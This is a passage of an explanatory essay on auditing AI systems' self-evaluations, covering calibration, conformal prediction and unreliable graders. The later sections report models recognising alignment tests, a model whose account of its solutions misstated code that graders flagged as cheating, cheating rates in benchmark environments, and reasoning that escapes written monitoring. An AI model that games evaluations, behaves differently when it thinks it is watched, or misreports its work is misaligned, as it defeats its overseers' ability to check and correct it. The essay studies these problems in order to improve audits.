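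The theorem gives no reason to doubt the system's proofs, which may all be correct. But a system's proof of its own trustworthiness would not be reassuring. A sound system cannot prove its own consistency, while an inconsistent one can, because it can prove every statement. Adding "this system is trustworthy" as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem also applies to the stronger system that results.

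*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that designs a more capable successor and might want to let the successor take any action the successor can prove safe. To justify this, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, which it can't do if the successor's reasoning is at least as strong as its own. The agent could give the successor a weaker logic that the agent can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

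Löb's theorem can also make an agent misjudge its options in a way that more thought doesn't correct. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take $5 or $10, knows its own program, and chooses by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it proves "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It then takes the $5, which makes the sentence true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. The agent can prove that if the sentence is provable, then it is true, so by Löb's theorem a proof of the sentence exists. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5. It never takes the $10, so nothing it observes can reveal the mistake.

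These results limit systems that require a formal proof of their own reliability. A language model's confidence is not a formal proof, so the results don't directly limit how accurate that confidence can be.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), shows that a reasoner can have a useful kind of trust in itself if it accepts probabilities instead of certainty. The reasoner assigns a probability to each mathematical statement and revises it as a separate process proves more theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as market prices for shares that pay $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

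This requirement has many consequences. If statements of a recognizable kind kept proving true more often than their prices implied, a trader could get rich by buying them, so their prices have to rise. If no efficient strategy can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%. The paper's algorithm runs a growing list of possible traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades can make almost no profit.

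A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. If $\mathbb{P}_n$ is its probability on day $n$ and $m$ is a later day, then roughly

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(P \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}_m(P) > q\big) \gtrsim q.$$

Given that a logical inductor will later assign a conjecture a probability above 90%, it already assigns the conjecture at least about 90%. It also becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length will derive a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows very fast from day to day. Neither result conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the inductor doesn't prove that it is right and only assigns high probabilities, which are approximate.

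The approximation prevents paradox. If the inductor priced the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50%" at 30%, the sentence would be true and a trader should buy. At 70%, it would be false and a trader should sell. The price converges to 50%, and the inductor remains uncertain which side of 50% it is on.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. If the theorems the inductor receives came from a consistent theory that was false of the ordinary numbers, it would learn that theory's falsehoods and trust its later beliefs just as much. It differs from Roxanne because the theorems can contradict its prices.

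### What internal checks can catch

A contradiction reveals an error without outside help, as with the repair agent's incoherent estimates in an earlier example, although it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Finding no contradictions is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, and it is better evidence against random faults than against systematic ones. Alvin Goldman pointed out that people whose eyesight was wrong at random would notice, because they would form a mass of inconsistent beliefs. But as Cohen observes, a person to whom red things always look green would sort colored cards without any trouble.

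A failed prediction is more informative because the system doesn't choose the outcome. Excess surprise measures such failures over many outcomes. As with the metacognitive loop, this works only if the predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong.

A second process can also catch errors if it tends to fail on different questions from the first. Someone who has multiplied 17 by 24 can check the answer by dividing it by 24, which is less likely to repeat a slip than multiplying again. Wittgenstein described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Running one language model several times can be a similarly weak check, because the runs can repeat the same error.

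Agreement between processes is weaker evidence when they share more of their errors. Suppose each process is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and a shared fault makes them all wrong at the same time. The table shows how often a unanimous answer is right.

| Processes that all agree | No errors shared | Half of each one's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
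| 2 | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | More than 99.99% | 73% | 80% |

When half the errors are shared, agreement among all ten processes is weaker evidence that an answer is right than one process's answer alone. Ten processes that fail separately will seldom all be right at once, but a shared fault makes them agree every time, so unanimous agreement is a sign of a shared fault. The repair forecasts described earlier show a similar pattern, with three models that usually agreed and were usually wrong.

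The rate of agreement also doesn't show which column of the table applies to the system. Two processes that share half their errors, as in the table, agree on 82% of questions, and the answers they agree on are right 86% of the time. Two independent processes that are each wrong 10% of the time also agree on 82% of questions, but the answers they agree on are right 99% of the time. To distinguish these cases, someone has to supply questions whose answers are known from another source.

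## What outside checks would show that a self-evaluation tracks reality?

An auditor can score a system's estimates against cases whose answers are independently known. A good score may mean that the system can tell when it is right, but it may also mean that the system has only learned which topics are hard, or that the auditor chose a scoring rule that happened to suit the results. Each check in the table rules out one such alternative explanation.

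| Check | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Record estimates before the outcomes and score them on new cases | Someone fitted the estimates or the scoring rule to the results |
| Include cases where the system is consistently wrong | Confidence follows consistency, which usually goes with being right |
| Test at growing distance from the training data | The system has learned which familiar kinds of case go badly |
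| Compare with a predictor that never consults the system | Anyone could predict the results from the task |
| Alter the internal state and see whether the report changes | The report comes from the prompt, not from the state it describes |
| Recalibrate on outside data | An apparent improvement is only a uniform shift in the estimates |
| Carry out a random sample of rejected plans | Nearly any plan would have worked |

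An auditor needs several of these controls, because a self-evaluation can pass one and fail another. Blandfort and Pawar report that most of the positive correlations in their study failed at least one control.

### Choosing the cases

The auditor first finalises the wording of the questions and saves every estimate, along with an exact definition of success, before anyone can know the outcome. An auditor who tries twenty prompts on the same cases and reports the best one will get an inflated score, for the same reason that the highest-scoring plan tends to disappoint. Blandfort and Pawar chose each prompt on one group of test conditions, froze it and scored it once on another group. They also fixed their claims before looking at the second group's results. Because a low score means little if the behaviour was too noisy for anyone to predict, they estimated how well a perfect predictor could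 do given the noise in the measurements.

A random sample of questions contains few consistent errors, where the system gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions ten times each and never changes its answer on 700 of them, of which 600 are right and 100 wrong. A random sample of 100 questions would include only about ten of these errors. The auditor can instead compare the system's confidence in all 100 consistent errors with its confidence in 100 of the consistent right answers. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that confidence adds no useful information beyond consistency. Half of the answers in this sample are wrong, compared with one in seven of all the consistent answers, so to measure calibration the auditor would have to count each right answer six times.

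A repair agent could be tested on cases increasingly far from its training data, starting with new faults in a familiar code repository, then moving to an unfamiliar repository, and then to a framework released after training ended. If the agent's confidence ranks repairs well only in familiar repositories, that confidence probably depends on experience with similar cases, as trained confidence did in the earlier comparison of arithmetic and medicine.

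Invented cases can be a poor substitute for real ones. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios to resemble each of their evaluations and measured how models behaved in them. On average, behaviour in the new scenarios correlated only weakly with behaviour in the original evaluation (0.14). Showing the exact test items to the scenario generator didn't improve the correlation (0.11).

### Comparing and intervening

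A predictor that doesn't query the system might use the length of a task, its topic or the results of other systems. Such a predictor is harder to beat for some behaviours than for others. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.89 with a model's own rate of cheating on tasks, but −0.09 with its behaviour on one test of whether agents break company policies.

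A self-evaluation can be useful without beating the outside predictor if it adds information the predictor lacks. To test this, the auditor can predict outcomes from the outside information alone, then add the system's estimate and see whether predictions on new cases improve.

Researchers can test where a model's report comes from by altering the model's internal state. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their analysis suggested that a representation of Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They then ran a test that could have refuted this account. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as their account predicted.

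An auditor can treat a self-report the same way. If a repair agent's 92% estimate reflects an internal signal of doubt, strengthening that signal should lower the estimate, and a random change of the same size should have much less effect. The auditor should also try to produce the same report by changing only the prompt, as Singh and colleagues did with their gaslight condition. If that also works, the report isn't specific evidence of a change in the internal state.

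### A hundred tasks at 80%

Suppose a system gives 80% to each of 100 independent tasks, and 62 succeed. On its own forecast, the expected number of successes is 80, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4.$$

The result is 4.5 standard deviations below expectation. If the forecast were right, 62 or fewer successes would occur about once in 40,000 such audits.

The calculation assumes the tasks are independent. If they all come from one repository, a single misunderstanding could cause many repairs to fail. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 99\rho$. With a correlation of just 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 9.8 and the same shortfall is only 1.8 standard deviations, which is weak evidence against the forecast.

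If the tasks are independent, the auditor can correct the bias by reading 80% as 62%. But this doesn't show which tasks will fail, as with the earlier agent that gave every repair 73%. Another system might also average 80% and succeed on 62 of 100 tasks, but give 90% to 60 of the 100 and 65% to the other 40. The table compares the two systems before and after correction.

| Estimates | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC |
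|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 100 tasks | 0.268 | 0.236 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 60 tasks (48 succeed), 65% on 40 (14 succeed) | 0.229 | 0.187 | 0.73 |

Both systems were too confident by 18 points on average, but only the second system's confidence helped predict which tasks would fail. The table's correction was fitted and scored on the same tasks, which makes it look better than it is. A real audit would fit the correction on one set of tasks and test it on another, which would leave fewer failures for judging how well confidence separates failures from successes.

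Hanley and McNeil, who explained the AUROC with brain scans, also gave an approximate formula for its standard error. With $S$ successes, $F$ failures and an AUROC of $A$, it is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (S-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (F-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{SF}.$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For an AUROC of 0.73, the formula gives:

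| Cases left for the test | Successes | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many tasks | 620 | 380 | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| All 100 tasks | 62 | 38 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Half, after fitting a correction on the rest | 31 | 19 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| A third of that half, at one distance from training | 10 | 6 | 0.48 to 0.98 |
| 100 tasks by a more reliable system | 95 | 5 | 0.54 to 0.92 |

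With six failures, the result is compatible with both guessing and near-perfect ranking. A more reliable system is harder to audit because 100 tasks may produce only a few failures. The auditor then has to run more tasks or include harder ones.

### Plans the system rejected

Suppose an agent scores ten plans for each of 100 tasks and carries out only the one with the highest score. The chosen plans score 85% on average, and 60% of them work. An auditor then picks one rejected plan per task at random and runs it in an isolated copy of the software. The rejected plans score 40% on average.

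| Share of rejected plans that work | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 40% | The scores are about right on ordinary plans, and picking the highest inflated the winners' scores |
| 60% | The scores are no help in choosing |
| 15% | The scores are too high throughout, but they help the agent choose |

Without the rejected plans, these three agents would have identical records. The sample has to be random because an agent or engineer who picked the plans might favour ones that looked promising or obviously bad. If some plans are more likely to be selected than others, the auditor can correct for this by weighting each result by one divided by its plan's chance of selection.

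The same method works for a gate that blocks actions or a system that declines questions. If 60 randomly chosen blocked actions are all faulty, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all blocked actions were sound. Some plans, such as those that use real passwords, are too dangerous to run even in a copy. Experts can judge these plans instead, but they may make the same mistakes as the agent.

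### Conformal prediction

Recalibration corrects a probability. Conformal prediction uses outside data differently, to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Choose a score $V(x, y)$ that is higher when answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for case $x$ less well. One option is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
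2. Collect $N$ calibration cases with known answers, and compute the score of the right answer in each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, and call the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ the threshold $q$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate to allow.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at most $q$.

Suppose the repair agent has 99 past login faults with known causes, and an engineer wants the set to contain the right cause 90% of the time. The threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every cause to which the agent assigns a probability of at least 15%. For a new fault, the agent might assign 70% to a missing method, 20% to an expired certificate and 10% to a network problem, so the set would contain the first two.

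The procedure guarantees that

$$P\big(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X_{N+1})$ is the set for the new case and $Y_{N+1}$ is its right answer. The guarantee assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the only way to guarantee 90% is to include every possible answer.

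*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds for any score. Even random scores would achieve 90% coverage, but the sets would also keep about 90% of the wrong answers. Coverage alone is therefore no better evidence of knowledge than the calibration record of the forecaster in the previous section who knew nothing about rain. An auditor also has to check the size of the sets, because only an informative score makes them small.

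### Deciding when to ask for help

A system can use the size of the set to decide when to ask a person for help. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues applied this to robots that plan with language models. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup away, and there are two cups on the table. The robot acts if the set contains only one action, and otherwise asks which cup the person meant. The repair agent above would ask the engineer about the method and the certificate.

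A robot with a 90% guarantee can be right in fewer than 90% of the actions it takes without help. If 50 out of 100 cases have sets with a single action, and all ten errors are among them, only 40 of the 50 unassisted actions (80%) are right. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore targets the probability that a model is right when it chooses to answer.

The guarantee is also an average over cases, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out. A method that covers 98% of ordinary faults and 58% of unusual ones covers 90% overall if four out of five faults are ordinary. Calibrating separately within each group solves this if every group has enough cases. Removing the calibration cases that the model got wrong would make the sets smaller, but *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns that this breaks the guarantee.

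When a model writes its own list of candidate answers, the set can include only answers from that list. If the repair agent leaves the certificate off its list, no threshold will add it to the set. A confused system can therefore produce a small set of wrong answers, and this will show up in the calibration data only if they include similar failures.

Exchangeability is a demanding assumption for agents, because a software update can change which faults are common and an agent's own actions change the situations it meets next. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard conformal methods don't directly cover runs in which each step depends on what came before, and calibrating each step doesn't ensure the whole run is calibrated. For example, a run of twenty steps, each with a 98% chance of success, has a 67% chance of finishing without an error if errors are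 independent, but a 98% chance if they always occur together.

### When outcomes or graders are unreliable

All these checks assume that the auditor finds out what happened. Suppose another language model judges which of the 100 repairs worked. It accepts all 62 good repairs, but it also accepts half of the 38 bad ones because it repeats the same wrong diagnosis. It records 81 successes, so the 80% forecast looks almost perfect. Adding more tasks would make this false result look more certain. An engineer who re-examined 20 of the recorded successes at random would almost certainly find a bad repair.

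Reviewers can also trust a system's account of its work too much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes automatic graders that marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's work as cheating. Peralice at first thought the graders were wrong, based on the model's description of its solutions. But the numbers in that description differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences mattered.

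Slow outcomes can mislead an auditor as much as a bad grader can. If half of the bad repairs take more than a month to fail, a count after one month will also show 81 successes. A later count would be more accurate, but by then the company may have replaced the model.

Checking estimates of rare outcomes requires very large samples. If an agent estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that a repair will delete customer data, auditors would need to observe about 3,000 repairs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that. They can instead count more common warning signs, such as attempts to run destructive commands, but they need evidence of how often those lead to harm.

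People may also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose 62 of 100 repairs pass the tests, but engineers would keep only 50 of them. A forecast of 80% is clearly too high by either standard. A forecast of 60% is accurate if success means passing the tests, but about two standard deviations too high if it means the engineers would keep the repair. The auditor should report both results and have the engineers judge the repairs without seeing the forecasts.

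### Systems that recognise a test

Audit results apply to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way when it is not being audited. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that during an alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

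The figure doesn't show that the model could tell a test from real use, because it doesn't include how often the model had the same thought in ordinary conversations. If that rate were 90%, the thought would hardly distinguish the two, but if it were only 5%, the thought would be a strong sign of a test. The figure also doesn't show that the thought changed the model's behavior.

Recognizing a test can also make a model's results worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests measured how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misidentified what a test was measuring. Telling a model that it was in a test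 made no significant difference. Describing what the test measured changed the model's success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

By contrast, a small experiment by peralice tested models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour seemed to cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results may be compatible, because a model could also infer the test's purpose from a sentence about measuring behaviour. peralice calls the work very tentative.

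One remedy is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers start from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and test how a new model would respond. An auditor of self-evaluations can go further by collecting the system's estimates during real work and scoring them once the outcomes are known. The system then has no artificial test to recognise, although it may still suspect one.

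### Reading activations

Written reasoning may not reveal what a system has recognised. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Tools that read activations could help auditors see what a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

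Anthropic used such tools to audit Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the readings linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. The readings showed this link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this score doesn't show how, or how much, recognition changed the choices.

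*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which researchers used steering to suppress a representation that distinguishes tests from conversations. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while random changes had much smaller effects. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These experiments suggest that the models behaved better partly because they suspected a test. But some of the representations in the Sonnet experiment concerned fake or suspicious content in general, so suppressing them might also have made the model less wary of real wrongdoing.

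Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, turn activations into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Researchers measure success by

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2},$$

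where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ the average activation. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8. Each tool reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The method has produced useful leads. Descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. When researchers checked its training data, they found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses.

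Šekrst and Geld argue that a description isn't necessarily true just because the activation can be rebuilt accurately from it. Suppose a description includes the claims that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the claim about the model's decision could be false without lowering the score. Anthropic's researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation is hardest where the tool would be most useful, because nobody has independent evidence of an ordinary model's hidden objectives.

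The same problem arises with recognising tests. The descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic. Both results would also occur if the activation only represented how artificial a prompt looks. An auditor could try to separate the two explanations by including clumsy, artificial-looking requests from real users. If the descriptions mention testing just as often for those requests, the tool is probably detecting artificial prompts, and few mentions of testing during a realistic test would not show that the model believed the situation was real.
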